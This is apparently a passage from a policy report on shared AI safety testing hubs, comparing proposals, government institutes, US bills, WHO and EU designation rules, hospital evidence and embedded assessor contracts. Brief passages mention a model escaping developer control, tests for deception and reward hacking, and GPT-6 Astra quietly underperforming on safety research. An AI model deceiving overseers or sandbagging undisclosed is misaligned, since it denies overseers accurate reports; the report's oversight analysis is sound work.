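Outside evaluators could also organise themselves. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a body that would include both developers and independent evaluators. They thought the existing system had too few kinds of evaluator, spread evaluators' effort badly and gave them poor incentives.

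Developers in the consortium would give evaluators access to their models, and the evaluators would coordinate to avoid all examining the same risk. The results could inform developers' responsible scaling policies, which are promises to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a specified level of danger. If one developer's model reached that level, the consortium could help the others prepare a joint response. Unlike METR's separate agreements, the consortium would give all members common procedures.

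The consortium might not put the specialists in one organisation. If each evaluator kept its own staff and clients, the consortium might divide work better without shortening queues. To pool staff, it would have to be able to move an idle cyberattack expert from one evaluator to a job waiting at another.

Developers would also help govern the system used to evaluate them. A consortium could limit this conflict of interest by letting only members with no commercial stake in a model make decisions about it. Excluding developers altogether would be a simpler solution, but evaluators might then lose their access, since nobody can currently compel most developers to provide it.

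Ethics Nexus, a collaboration proposed in April 2025, would sort its members into tiers. Tiers can in principle discourage free riding by giving more to developers that contribute more staff or findings. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's research supports fixing contributions in some such way, because in their model two firms that shared everything without agreed contributions each did less research than before. But a safety hub can't sensibly withhold an urgent warning from its lowest tier, so it would do better to reserve privileges such as priority in the queue, or a say over future research, for the members that contribute most.

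#### An endowment instead of dues

In March 2026, the Tech Policy Institute proposed an endowed research institute. Donors, who might include developers, would give the money at the start, and the investment income would fund the institute's work. No developer could then punish the institute for an unwelcome finding by withholding the next year's funding.

An institute employing 100 specialists, as many as the three evaluator organisations in the 2025 census had between them, would need $50 million a year if each specialist cost $500,000 in total. If it could safely spend 4% of its capital annually, it would need an endowment of $1.25 billion, before paying for any computing power. On the same terms, the $10 million with which the AI Safety Fund began would yield $400,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one specialist.

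Even if the institute were financially independent, a developer that disliked its findings could stop sharing models with it. This is a severe problem for testing but a smaller one for research, much of which can use public models. An endowment therefore suits a research hub better than it suits METR, whose work depends on access to unreleased models.

### Government institutes

Two governments already run something close to a testing hub, although neither has the authority that most of these proposals assume.

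The British government founded UK AISI in 2023. Its technical staff are public employees, and developers give it early access to some models in exchange for test results. No developer owns it, and it doesn't have to sell its services to them. But Parliament gave it no power to demand models when it was set up, so developers could legally withhold them. In September 2026, Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The joint appointment should bring test results to ministers quickly, but it also ties the institute more closely to the government of the day, which foreign developers may not welcome.

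CAISI, the American counterpart, has agreements with more developers than took part in METR's pilot. In May 2026 it signed agreements on national security testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026). It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and renegotiated its agreements with them to fit the administration's policies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover testing before release and give five companies the same tester, which makes CAISI close to being a hub.

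CAISI has too little money and too few powers for its job. It has to manage these voluntary agreements, test foreign models and, in theory, coordinate work across the federal government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would raise its budget to $20 million, the most that House rules allow. At METR's top advertised salary, that would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. One expert told Transformer that with this money CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

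Some proposals would build on CAISI instead of founding a new body. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, would make CAISI the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety. The federal framework proposed in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) went further. Under it, the government would test every covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the outset, and would set minimum standards that could be raised but never lowered.

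#### Political control

Whoever runs the government may use a government hub for purposes other than safety. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The government's interventions over Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which Axios describes as improvised regulation, give developers some reason to worry about this.

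Secrecy adds to this worry. In June, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. Leading companies agreed to it at the White House in August, but the administration did not plan to publish the terms. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A company that has not seen the rules cannot tell whether the reviewers are treating it the same as its larger competitors.

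Defenders of a public body answer that industry control is worse. ARI argues that if companies may define safety for themselves, there are no standards at all. Its framework would let the government go beyond the published standards only when they didn't yet cover an imminent threat, and a court would promptly review the decision. This wouldn't remove politics from testing, but it would let developers appeal. Neither industry nor nonprofit hubs have offered anything as definite.

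### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Anthropic has also shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises that draft.

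| Bill or draft | Evaluation | Power over models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A Commerce Department regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A Commerce Department regulator | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
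| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a government hub with embedded assessors. Evaluators who work inside several companies for one employer could learn each company's systems and apply that experience at the next. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and only one Republican backs it.

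Anthropic's draft would create a register of evaluators rather than a single hub. The evaluators would regularly review each covered developer and would have 72 hours to report any imminent danger of the kinds listed in the draft. The government could intervene only if it could foresee that a model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt over 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused that much damage or widespread deaths. Evaluators might therefore find serious faults in a model that the government had no power to stop.

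A register lets new evaluators enter the market and avoids dependence on one institution. It could also divide the few specialists among more organizations. Congress could partly address this by letting evaluators share testing facilities, or by registering a hub alongside smaller competitors.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan for mandatory audits and embedded evaluators "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but the makers of many small custom models cannot. Under the framework on which Anthropic based its draft, the rules would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. That would exempt most of the companies Sacks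 has in mind. Safety advocates object that the rules would cover too little, since someone can download a small model and strip out its safeguards.

A hub could reduce fixed costs. If several developers shared secure premises and one set of specialists, and paid according to their size, a newcomer would not have to build a testing programme from nothing. The voluntary White House accord instead relies on companies' internal controls, audits and boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). CNA adds that each signatory will aim to have an independent committee of its own board review compliance by the end of January 2027. These arrangements would not give any two companies the same reviewers.

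### International laboratories

With a national institute as the hub, developers still answer to one country's government. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered an "AI Safety Project", modeled on large scientific collaborations, that would bring leading researchers together with large amounts of computing power. Developers would agree to give it access to their models. The project would do safety research for everyone and would not build competing products.

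Ho and colleagues recognised that such a project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models. Mark Xu has a similar worry about the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic. Letting researchers divide their time between the project and a developer would partly solve this, but each developer would then worry about what its researchers told the others.

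Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and a coauthor of the 2023 paper, later proposed a larger "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. The project would pool the resources of many countries and companies in a civilian effort to develop AI safely and securely. Safety and security specialists who now work for competitors would become colleagues.

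Brundage's project is more than a hub because it would also build advanced AI. Governments could adopt only its safety functions: a common research staff, secure computing facilities and joint testing. They would lose the project's main attraction, an end to the race between its partners, but might find this narrower version much easier to agree on.

A joint AI laboratory could also follow the example of high-containment biology laboratories. Biologists study the deadliest viruses only in buildings designed to contain them, and a joint laboratory could confine the most dangerous AI experiments in a similar way. Researchers from rival countries would work there instead of taking models home.

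The comparison fails on security, because a biology laboratory mainly has to contain what it studies, while an AI laboratory would also have to prevent the theft of model weights. Some of its own visitors might work for a government that wanted them. A stolen copy would have commercial and military value, and the laboratory might never detect the theft. The facility could begin with models whose weights are already public, so that researchers could practise working together without exposing secrets, although they would learn less about the newest systems.

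In July 2026, Altman called for an international forum to set standards. Such a forum would need less trust than a shared laboratory. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can physically examine aircraft and uranium enrichment plants, but developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. A forum without inspectors would have to rely on what developers and governments told it.

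China is the largest gap in all of these plans. Hassabis would apply the American body's standards to every frontier model, wherever it was developed, and hopes that they will become international standards, but he does not explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Some Chinese developers also reject the premise behind such tests. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access to the technology, which is hard to reconcile with tests that might keep a model off the market. Chinese developers would have more reason to join a laboratory that their own government helped to run, but American developers would then have more to fear from sharing their models with it.

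### How the proposals compare

Most of these institutions would test models or set rules for testing them, while the endowed institute and the international laboratories would focus more on research. Hardly any are designed for emergencies. The Standards Authority would write rules for reporting incidents, and Hassabis's body would help repair models after release, but neither plan describes a team that could start investigating an attack the same day.

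| Proposal | Who would work there | What members give | What members get | Who controls it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Assist Clause | OpenAI's own staff | A concern for safety and shared values | Help from OpenAI | OpenAI decides whether to help; the other project would presumably direct the work | Not known to have been used |
| Hassabis's standards body | Technical specialists, with help from national laboratories | Money and models up to 30 days before release | Prestige and, later, entry to the US market | A board with an independent majority, under federal oversight | Federal plan stalled |
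| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided; may not include testers | Compliance with common standards; other terms undecided | Common standards and accredited auditors | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting it up | Planned |
| Consortium for risk evaluations | Independent evaluators | Access to models | Coordinated tests and responses | Developers and evaluators together | Proposal |
| Endowed research institute | Safety researchers | Possibly a share of the endowment | Research results | Its own governing body | Proposal |
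| UK AISI | Public employees | Voluntary access to models | Test results | British government | Operating |
| CAISI | Public employees | Voluntary access to models | National security tests | US Commerce Department | Operating with few resources |
| Regulator in the three bills | Government evaluators | Access required by law | Permission to release, under the MONITOR Act | US Commerce Department | Not law |
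| International laboratory | Researchers from several countries | Money from states and access from developers | Shared research and secure facilities | Participating states | Proposals |

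## How a hub is chosen, reviewed and replaced

If developers or a government wanted one of these institutions as a hub, they would have to choose it, decide how long to keep it and have a way to replace it. Nobody has done this for AI safety, but health authorities do it routinely. The World Health Organization designates existing institutes, university departments and laboratories as "collaborating centres" to help with its programmes, and works with more than 800 of them. WHO (2026) traces the system to a 1949 decision to use other institutions' expertise instead of building its own research institutes. The European Union designates reference laboratories to develop and check test methods for food, animal diseases and medical products.

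Some of the EU laboratories do work much like a testing hub's. They examine diagnostic tests from competing manufacturers, including those in the highest-risk class, such as tests that screen donated blood for HIV. According to the European Commission's *EU reference laboratories (EURLs)*, they verify that these products perform as they should and then test batches of them. Their job is easier than an AI tester's in one respect, because they check the manufacturer's claims about what a product does, while an AI tester often has to look for abilities that nobody has claimed or noticed.

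### Defining the task

The EU decides whether it needs a reference laboratory before it looks for candidates. Under the food and animal health rules in *Decision to establish a European Union reference laboratory* (2017), the European Commission may establish one only where official checks depend on the quality and uniformity of test methods and results, and where there is a recognised need for common practice. In AI, establishing the need first would make it harder for an organisation to shape the job around what it already does.

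WHO staff who propose a centre must explain which programme needs it and why a looser form of collaboration would not be enough. WHO normally designates only the department that will do the work. For example, the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced that WHO had renewed its designation for four years, but the renewal covered only its Science and Research group, which makes the physical standards that laboratories use to check vaccines and other biological medicines.

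WHO also lists what a centre may not do in that role, such as advise governments on policy or represent WHO. A similar list might make an AI hub easier to accept. It could, for example, rule out coordinating a slowdown, a power that Hassabis would give his standards body.

### Entry criteria and selection

A candidate must meet eight criteria in WHO's manual. Most are broad, such as high scientific standing, well-qualified staff, and stable personnel and funding. The most concrete is at least two years of completed joint work with WHO. Institutions that are mainly commercial are not eligible, nor are membership bodies such as professional associations.

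Applied to AI, these rules would exclude the Frontier Model Forum and any developer that wanted to serve its rivals. The two-year rule would favour UK AISI and CAISI, which have worked with developers for at least that long, over the planned Standards Authority. A record of joint work is good evidence of competence, but requiring one protects established institutions from better newcomers. A trial on models that are already public could provide similar evidence in a few months.

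A member of WHO's own staff proposes each centre. Technical reviewers, officials who check for conflicts of interest and senior managers all examine the proposal before it reaches the Director-General. WHO then consults the government of the centre's host country. Under WHO's procedure, a government that doesn't reply by the deadline counts as having agreed.

The EU held an open competition to choose its diagnostics laboratories. The European Commission called for applications in July 2022, national governments submitted them by the end of March 2023, and a selection board judged them. Each government first had to verify that its candidate met the criteria. Under this procedure, manufacturers neither nominated nor judged the laboratories that would test their products. But applications alone took about eight months, whereas the signatories of the White House accord have less than one month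 to hire their auditors.

### Duties during the term

The rules for the diagnostics laboratories address several problems that AI testers complain about. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/944* (2022), the laboratory contracts with a notified body, an organisation that certifies medical devices, not with the manufacturer. The notified body may use only one laboratory for each device and task, so it can't commission several assessments and keep the most favourable.

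A laboratory may not refuse such a request within its designated field. It decides which tests are necessary, explains its choice and has 60 days to deliver an opinion. The 60 days begin only when the laboratory has a signed contract, all the documents, the samples, and any special equipment and training it needs from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is late with any of these, the deadline moves back. AI testers have no right to extra time when a developer grants access late.

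A duty to accept every request could overwhelm a small hub. When the EU laboratories have too much work, they may contract some out to a laboratory that is competent and follows the same rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The designated laboratory remains responsible for the result. An AI hub could borrow testers in the same way during a rush of releases, although it would draw on the same few specialists.

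The laboratories may not design, make or sell the kinds of product they test, or enter a joint commercial venture with a manufacturer in their field. Their staff may not have financial interests in the industry that could affect their impartiality. In AI, this rule would require some former employees of frontier developers to sell their shares before joining a hub.

### Proficiency tests

The laboratories that do the testing also have to be checked. In a proficiency test, several laboratories analyse the same material and an organiser compares their results. EU reference laboratories for food organise these tests for national laboratories and follow up on poor results. Diagnostics laboratories that share a field must decide at least every two years which of their methods need a proficiency test. They then share the results with each other and correct any methods that give inconsistent results.

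An outside group could test an AI hub by training models with hidden faults, mixing them with ordinary models and seeing which faults the hub found. This would be useful even without a second hub for comparison, because the group would know the right answers. But a hub that missed 14% of such faults would still have about a 5% chance of finding all of 20 planted ones, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. A perfect score on 20 faults would therefore be good evidence only that the miss rate was below about 14%, and only for the kinds of faults the group had thought to plant.

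### Renewal and removal

The two systems end a designation very differently. The table compares WHO's centres with the EU's food and animal health laboratories.

| | WHO collaborating centre | EU reference laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Director-General; a regional director for renewals | European Commission |
| Length of term | Four years, renewable for up to four more | At least five years, or no fixed end with regular reviews |
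| Routine checks | Annual report, and a review of performance and need before renewal | Commission inspections, and accreditation to an international laboratory standard |
| Removal | Automatic at the end of the term unless renewed; earlier with three months' notice from either side | Withdrawal or another measure if the laboratory breaks its requirements, after it has commented |

Under its assessment rules, WHO judges a centre on the quality and timeliness of its work and its ability to work internationally. A centre that does well on all three can still lose its place, because managers' duties, as WHO describes them, also include asking at the start of each two-year planning cycle which centres they no longer need.

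Staff should begin renewing a WHO centre's designation six to nine months before the term ends. If they don't finish in time, the designation lapses even if everyone involved supports renewal, though WHO allows two extra months in exceptional circumstances. The lapse rule prevents a centre from keeping its title through neglect, which is sensible when there are 800 centres. If there were only one AI hub, however, a developer that disliked it could get rid of it by delaying the paperwork, and testing would stop until members agreed on a successor.

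The grounds for removal matter even more to a tester. WHO may end a designation early "when warranted" and publishes no list of reasons. If members of an AI hub had the same right, they could dismiss it three months after an embarrassing report without giving a reason. The EU procedure is safer because the Commission must find that the laboratory has broken a stated requirement and must consider the laboratory's comments before withdrawing the designation.

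Neither system deals well with an institution whose best people leave. If all the staff of a WHO-designated institution move to another one, the original keeps the designation and the new one has to apply from the beginning. Much of an AI testing group's ability may depend on a few senior researchers. Unless the departure of named staff triggers a review, members could be left with a hub that met the criteria when they chose it but can no longer do the work.

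A term of four or five years helps a hub recruit and gives it some protection from its members, but its methods could be out of date within months. EU accreditation rules offer a partial solution. A laboratory's accreditation can allow it to adopt new or modified methods after validating them itself, without waiting for the accreditation body to assess each one. An AI hub could likewise keep its designation for several years while changing its tests as often as necessary.

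### Stroke care in London and Greater Manchester

A careful procedure doesn't guarantee better results. The best evidence that designating hubs can improve results comes from hospitals, where researchers can count deaths. In 2010, London and Greater Manchester each designated a few hospitals to treat strokes in the first 72 hours, when rapid brain scans and specialist care matter most.

In London, 30 hospitals had provided stroke care. Planners used a model of travel times to choose eight specialist units, so that nobody would be more than 30 minutes from one by ambulance. Every stroke patient was supposed to go to one of these units, at any time of day. Greater Manchester had intended to do the same but narrowed the plan, partly because of worries about moving so many patients long distances. It designated three specialist units, two of which worked only on weekdays from 7 am to 7 pm, and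 sent them only patients who arrived within four hours of their first symptoms. The rest went to ordinary district centres.

*Impact of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas on mortality* (Morris, Hunter and colleagues, 2014) studied 258,915 stroke patients admitted between January 2008 and March 2012. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in each city with the change in the rest of England over the same period, so that national improvements in stroke care aren't counted as effects of the new units. It also adjusted for age, type of stroke, other illnesses and deprivation.

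London's death rate within 90 days fell by 1.1 percentage points more than the rest of England's (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.1). This is a relative reduction of 5%, or about 168 fewer deaths in 21 months. Greater Manchester's death rate fell no faster than the rest of England's, although its patients' average hospital stay fell by more than London's. A hub's turnaround times could likewise improve without the models it tests becoming any safer.

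Greater Manchester's rule was narrower than London's, and its hospitals and ambulance crews followed it less closely. Of the patients who arrived within four hours, 36% did not reach a specialist unit. In London, ambulances took 98.7% of stroke patients to the right place. Morris and colleagues could not tell whether the narrower rule or the poorer adherence caused the difference in deaths.

In 2015 Greater Manchester opened its specialist units to all stroke patients and extended the hours of the two part-time units. The follow-up study, *Impact and sustainability of centralising acute stroke services in English metropolitan areas* (Morris, Ramsay and colleagues, 2019), compared the year after this change with the years before. Unadjusted 90-day mortality fell from 22.7% to 19.6% in Greater Manchester and from 23.3% to 21.3% in the rest of England outside London. The fall was 1.1 percentage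 points larger in Greater Manchester, or 1.3 points after adjusting for differences between patients.

| | London from 2010 | Greater Manchester, 2010–2015 | Greater Manchester from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients meant for specialist units | All | Those arriving within four hours | All |
| Share treated there | 93% (2010–12) | 39% (2010–12) | 86% (2015/16) |
| Extra change in 90-day mortality | −1.1 points | No significant change | −1.3 points (borderline) |
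| Extra change in length of stay | −1.4 days | −2.0 days | A further −1.5 days |

The city-wide fall in deaths after 2015 was not quite statistically significant. The fall among patients treated in the specialist units was significant, at 1.8 percentage points, or about 69 fewer deaths a year. But those units may have received a different mix of patients once the rule changed. The share of patients treated in them had also been rising before 2015, from 39% to 64%, so the new rule can't explain the whole increase. London maintained its results until the study ended in 2016.

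The main weakness of both studies is that the hospital records did not include stroke severity. Audit data showed no obvious shift in severity, but Morris and colleagues could not rule one out. An earlier before-and-after study, *Impact on Clinical and Cost Outcomes of a Centralized Approach*, estimated a larger benefit in London, with a 12% relative reduction in deaths at 90 days and savings of £811 per patient. That study had only 307 patients from before the change, so the 5% from the national data is more reliable.

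Concentrating expertise may also worsen results elsewhere. The follow-up cites research that found worse outcomes after 2010 for London stroke patients who did not reach a specialist unit. An AI hub that recruited the best testers could similarly leave the models it doesn't cover with weaker testing than they get now.

### American trauma centres

US states designate hospitals as trauma centres, mostly using criteria from the American College of Surgeons. Level 1 is the highest designation. *A national evaluation of the effect of trauma-center care on mortality* (MacKenzie and colleagues, 2006) compared 18 level 1 centres with 51 hospitals that had no trauma centre, across 14 states. The researchers had complete data on 5,191 adults with moderate to severe injuries. To make the groups comparable, they weighted patients by how likely someone with their characteristics was to be treated at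 a trauma centre.

After this adjustment, 7.6% of patients died in hospital at trauma centres and 9.5% elsewhere. Within a year, 10.4% and 13.8% had died, a relative reduction of 25% (95% confidence interval 5% to 40%). The most severely injured patients seemed to benefit most. However, weighting can correct only for differences that researchers have measured, and the study did not follow the same hospitals before and after designation, so the lower death rates may arise because good hospitals are more likely to be designated.

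By contrast, *Comparison of survival outcomes among older adults with major trauma* (Nguyen and Sanghavi, 2023) found that thirty-day mortality among older patients was 2.2 percentage points higher at level 1 centres than at similarly large hospitals without the designation. The study used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Among patients who came by ambulance, whose records included more detail about care before arrival, there was no significant difference. The overall gap may therefore reflect sicker patients rather than worse treatment. Nguyen and Sanghavi also note that the 2006 study found no benefit for older adults and left out people who died within 30 minutes of arrival, when a trauma team might matter most.

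Where designated trauma centres do better, the designation criteria may not be the reason. One criterion was that a level 1 centre should admit at least 240 severely injured patients a year. *The Effect of Trauma Center Designation and Trauma Volume on Outcome* (Demetriades, Martin and colleagues, 2005) examined 12,254 patients with especially dangerous injuries and called the criteria arbitrary and never validated. Mortality was lower at level 1 centres than at level 2 centres (25.3% against 29.3%), but level 1 centres below the 240-patient threshold did as well as those above it. Other studies disagree about whether volume matters, and some found that patients with the worst injuries were more likely to survive at very busy centres.

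Designation can also lose its meaning if too many institutions obtain it. The number of level 1 centres rose from 190 in 2002 to 218 in 2019. The surgeons' committee that writes the criteria warned in 2014 and 2021 that the business interests of powerful hospitals were shaping designations.

### Measuring a safety hub

The hospital studies were possible because thousands of people have similar strokes and it is clear who survived. The first study included 33,698 stroke admissions in London alone. Frontier developers release far fewer models, the models differ, and a dangerous fault may never be discovered.

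A calculation with invented figures gives an idea of the difficulty. Suppose 10% of releases now have a serious fault that testers miss, and a hub would halve this to 5%. The standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

Researchers would need about 431 releases before the hub opened and the same number afterwards. If developers together released 40 models a year, each period would last nearly 11 years. Even that assumes every missed fault is eventually discovered and models stay similar enough to compare.

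Hospitals also measure whether staff follow good practice, such as scanning a patient's brain within an hour. In Greater Manchester, the share of patients scanned within an hour rose from 49% to 61% in the year after the 2015 change. These measures are informative because earlier research had linked good practice to survival. An AI hub could record how many models it received and how much access it had, but nobody has yet shown that either predicts fewer disasters.

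Members would therefore have to judge the hub mainly on how well it finds planted faults and on whether models reached it as agreed. The second measure is the most direct lesson from the two cities. If a hub tests only models above a high threshold, or if developers often find reasons to skip it, designating it may improve safety as little as Greater Manchester's first scheme improved survival.

### Possible criteria for an AI hub

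The criteria below for a testing hub are inferred from these health and food systems, and no AI body has adopted them. A research hub could do without the deadline, and an emergency hub would need a much shorter one. The numbers are judgements. For example, the three-year term is shorter than the WHO and EU terms because AI changes faster, but it should still give a hub enough time to recruit people and learn members' systems.

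| Step | Criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task | Write down what the hub will test and what it may not do before inviting candidates | EU decision on need; WHO's excluded activities |
| Set entry criteria | No development or sale of frontier models, no staff with shares in members, and a six-month trial that includes planted faults | EU independence rules; WHO's two years of joint work |
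| Choose | An open call, judged by a panel with no financial stake in any member | EU selection board |
| Set coverage | Every member's models above a stated capability level, with the share that reached the hub published each year | London and Greater Manchester |
| Set duties | Accept every covered model and report within 60 days of receiving full access | EU diagnostics laboratories |
| Review | At least 20 planted faults a year from an outside group, and an update of test methods every six months | EU proficiency tests, but more frequent |
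| Fix the term | Three years, with renewal starting nine months before the end and an early review if named senior staff leave | WHO's renewal timetable, with a remedy for its rule on departing staff |
| Remove | Only for published reasons, such as failed proficiency tests or a conflict of interest, and after the hub has replied | EU withdrawal procedure |
| Replace | The old hub continues until its successor has passed the entry trial, unless it has become unsafe to use | A change from WHO's automatic lapse |

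Developers would probably object most to the 60 days. They could shorten the delay by giving the hub earlier versions of the model during training, so that its staff already knew the model when the final version arrived.

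## How a hub gets access to rivals' models and keeps their secrets

If a hub's 60 days start only when it has full access, its members must first agree what full access means. In the autumn of 2026, developers and outside assessors were negotiating this one contract at a time, and much of the work had barely begun by early December. The contracts therefore show which terms developers will accept, but it is too early to tell how well those terms work.

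### From request to report

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, is one of the four organisations OpenAI chose as embedded assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, gives the terms of a six-week pilot. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

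OpenAI must first approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check outsiders before showing them an unreleased model, but it could use the same grounds to keep out a known critic. Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides desks and devices.

The team will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought. It will also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe enough. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Since OpenAI selects the tests, the team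 could still get too favourable a picture if the ones it sees are better than the rest.

The team will work at OpenAI's offices. Developers have also discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*. An observer could stop someone from copying a secret, but would also learn what the assessors were looking for. Employees might also speak less freely with a colleague listening.

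Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has the most detailed public rules about talking to staff. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI approves a list of employees they may talk to. They can ask to speak to others, but if someone who isn't on the list approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports.

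Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact. But asking for confirmation reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard, and OpenAI may be able to guess who said it. After the dismissals in October, employees have reason to worry about that. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews instead.

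Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for security flaws, which attackers could exploit, but if the finding concerns a model that is about to go on sale, the public may learn of it too late. A hub's contract could set a maximum delay and let the hub check the fix. CNA reports that after METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

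Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report. It is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of OpenAI's structure, so no outside body can overrule the company.

The strictest limit applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may test at least one but may not publish any results about it. If that model turned out to deceive its operators, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. Yet Marius Hobbhahn is referring to these internal models when he argues that the danger begins before release.

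### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know how much access an assessor had before they can judge the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January 2026, and is the recommended minimum for frontier AI. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
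- **AAL-2** is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. Auditors would take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Depending on the level, auditors might see a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company made decisions, and how it divides its computing power. By these definitions, Transluce's pilot looks like AAL-1, because it covers one set of tests and OpenAI selects the material. Anthropic's agreement with METR, described below, is closer to AAL-2, but neither arrangement could rule out deception.

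A hub would need to scrutinize all its members at the same level. If one member allowed AAL-2 access and another only AAL-1, testers would probably find more faults at the member that gave more access, and its openness might then make it look less safe. Setting a minimum level for every member would reduce this problem, as would printing the level beside each verdict.

Audit findings also go out of date, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when any of them no longer holds. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards would lapse when the developer replaced them.

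The paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another option is to have an AI system read the material and summarize it for the auditors. That would be risky if the developer's own model wrote the summary, since GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without disclosing it.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

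Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

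Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories they agreed on in advance. METR may publicly object to a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Anthropic says it keeps approval rights over new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. This is reasonable as a trial period, but readers might never find out about a report that Anthropic refused to approve.

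METR's terms are much better than those under discussion shortly before. According to The Indian Express' sources, both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what assessors published on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for independent assessments, broad access to models and protection from retaliation.

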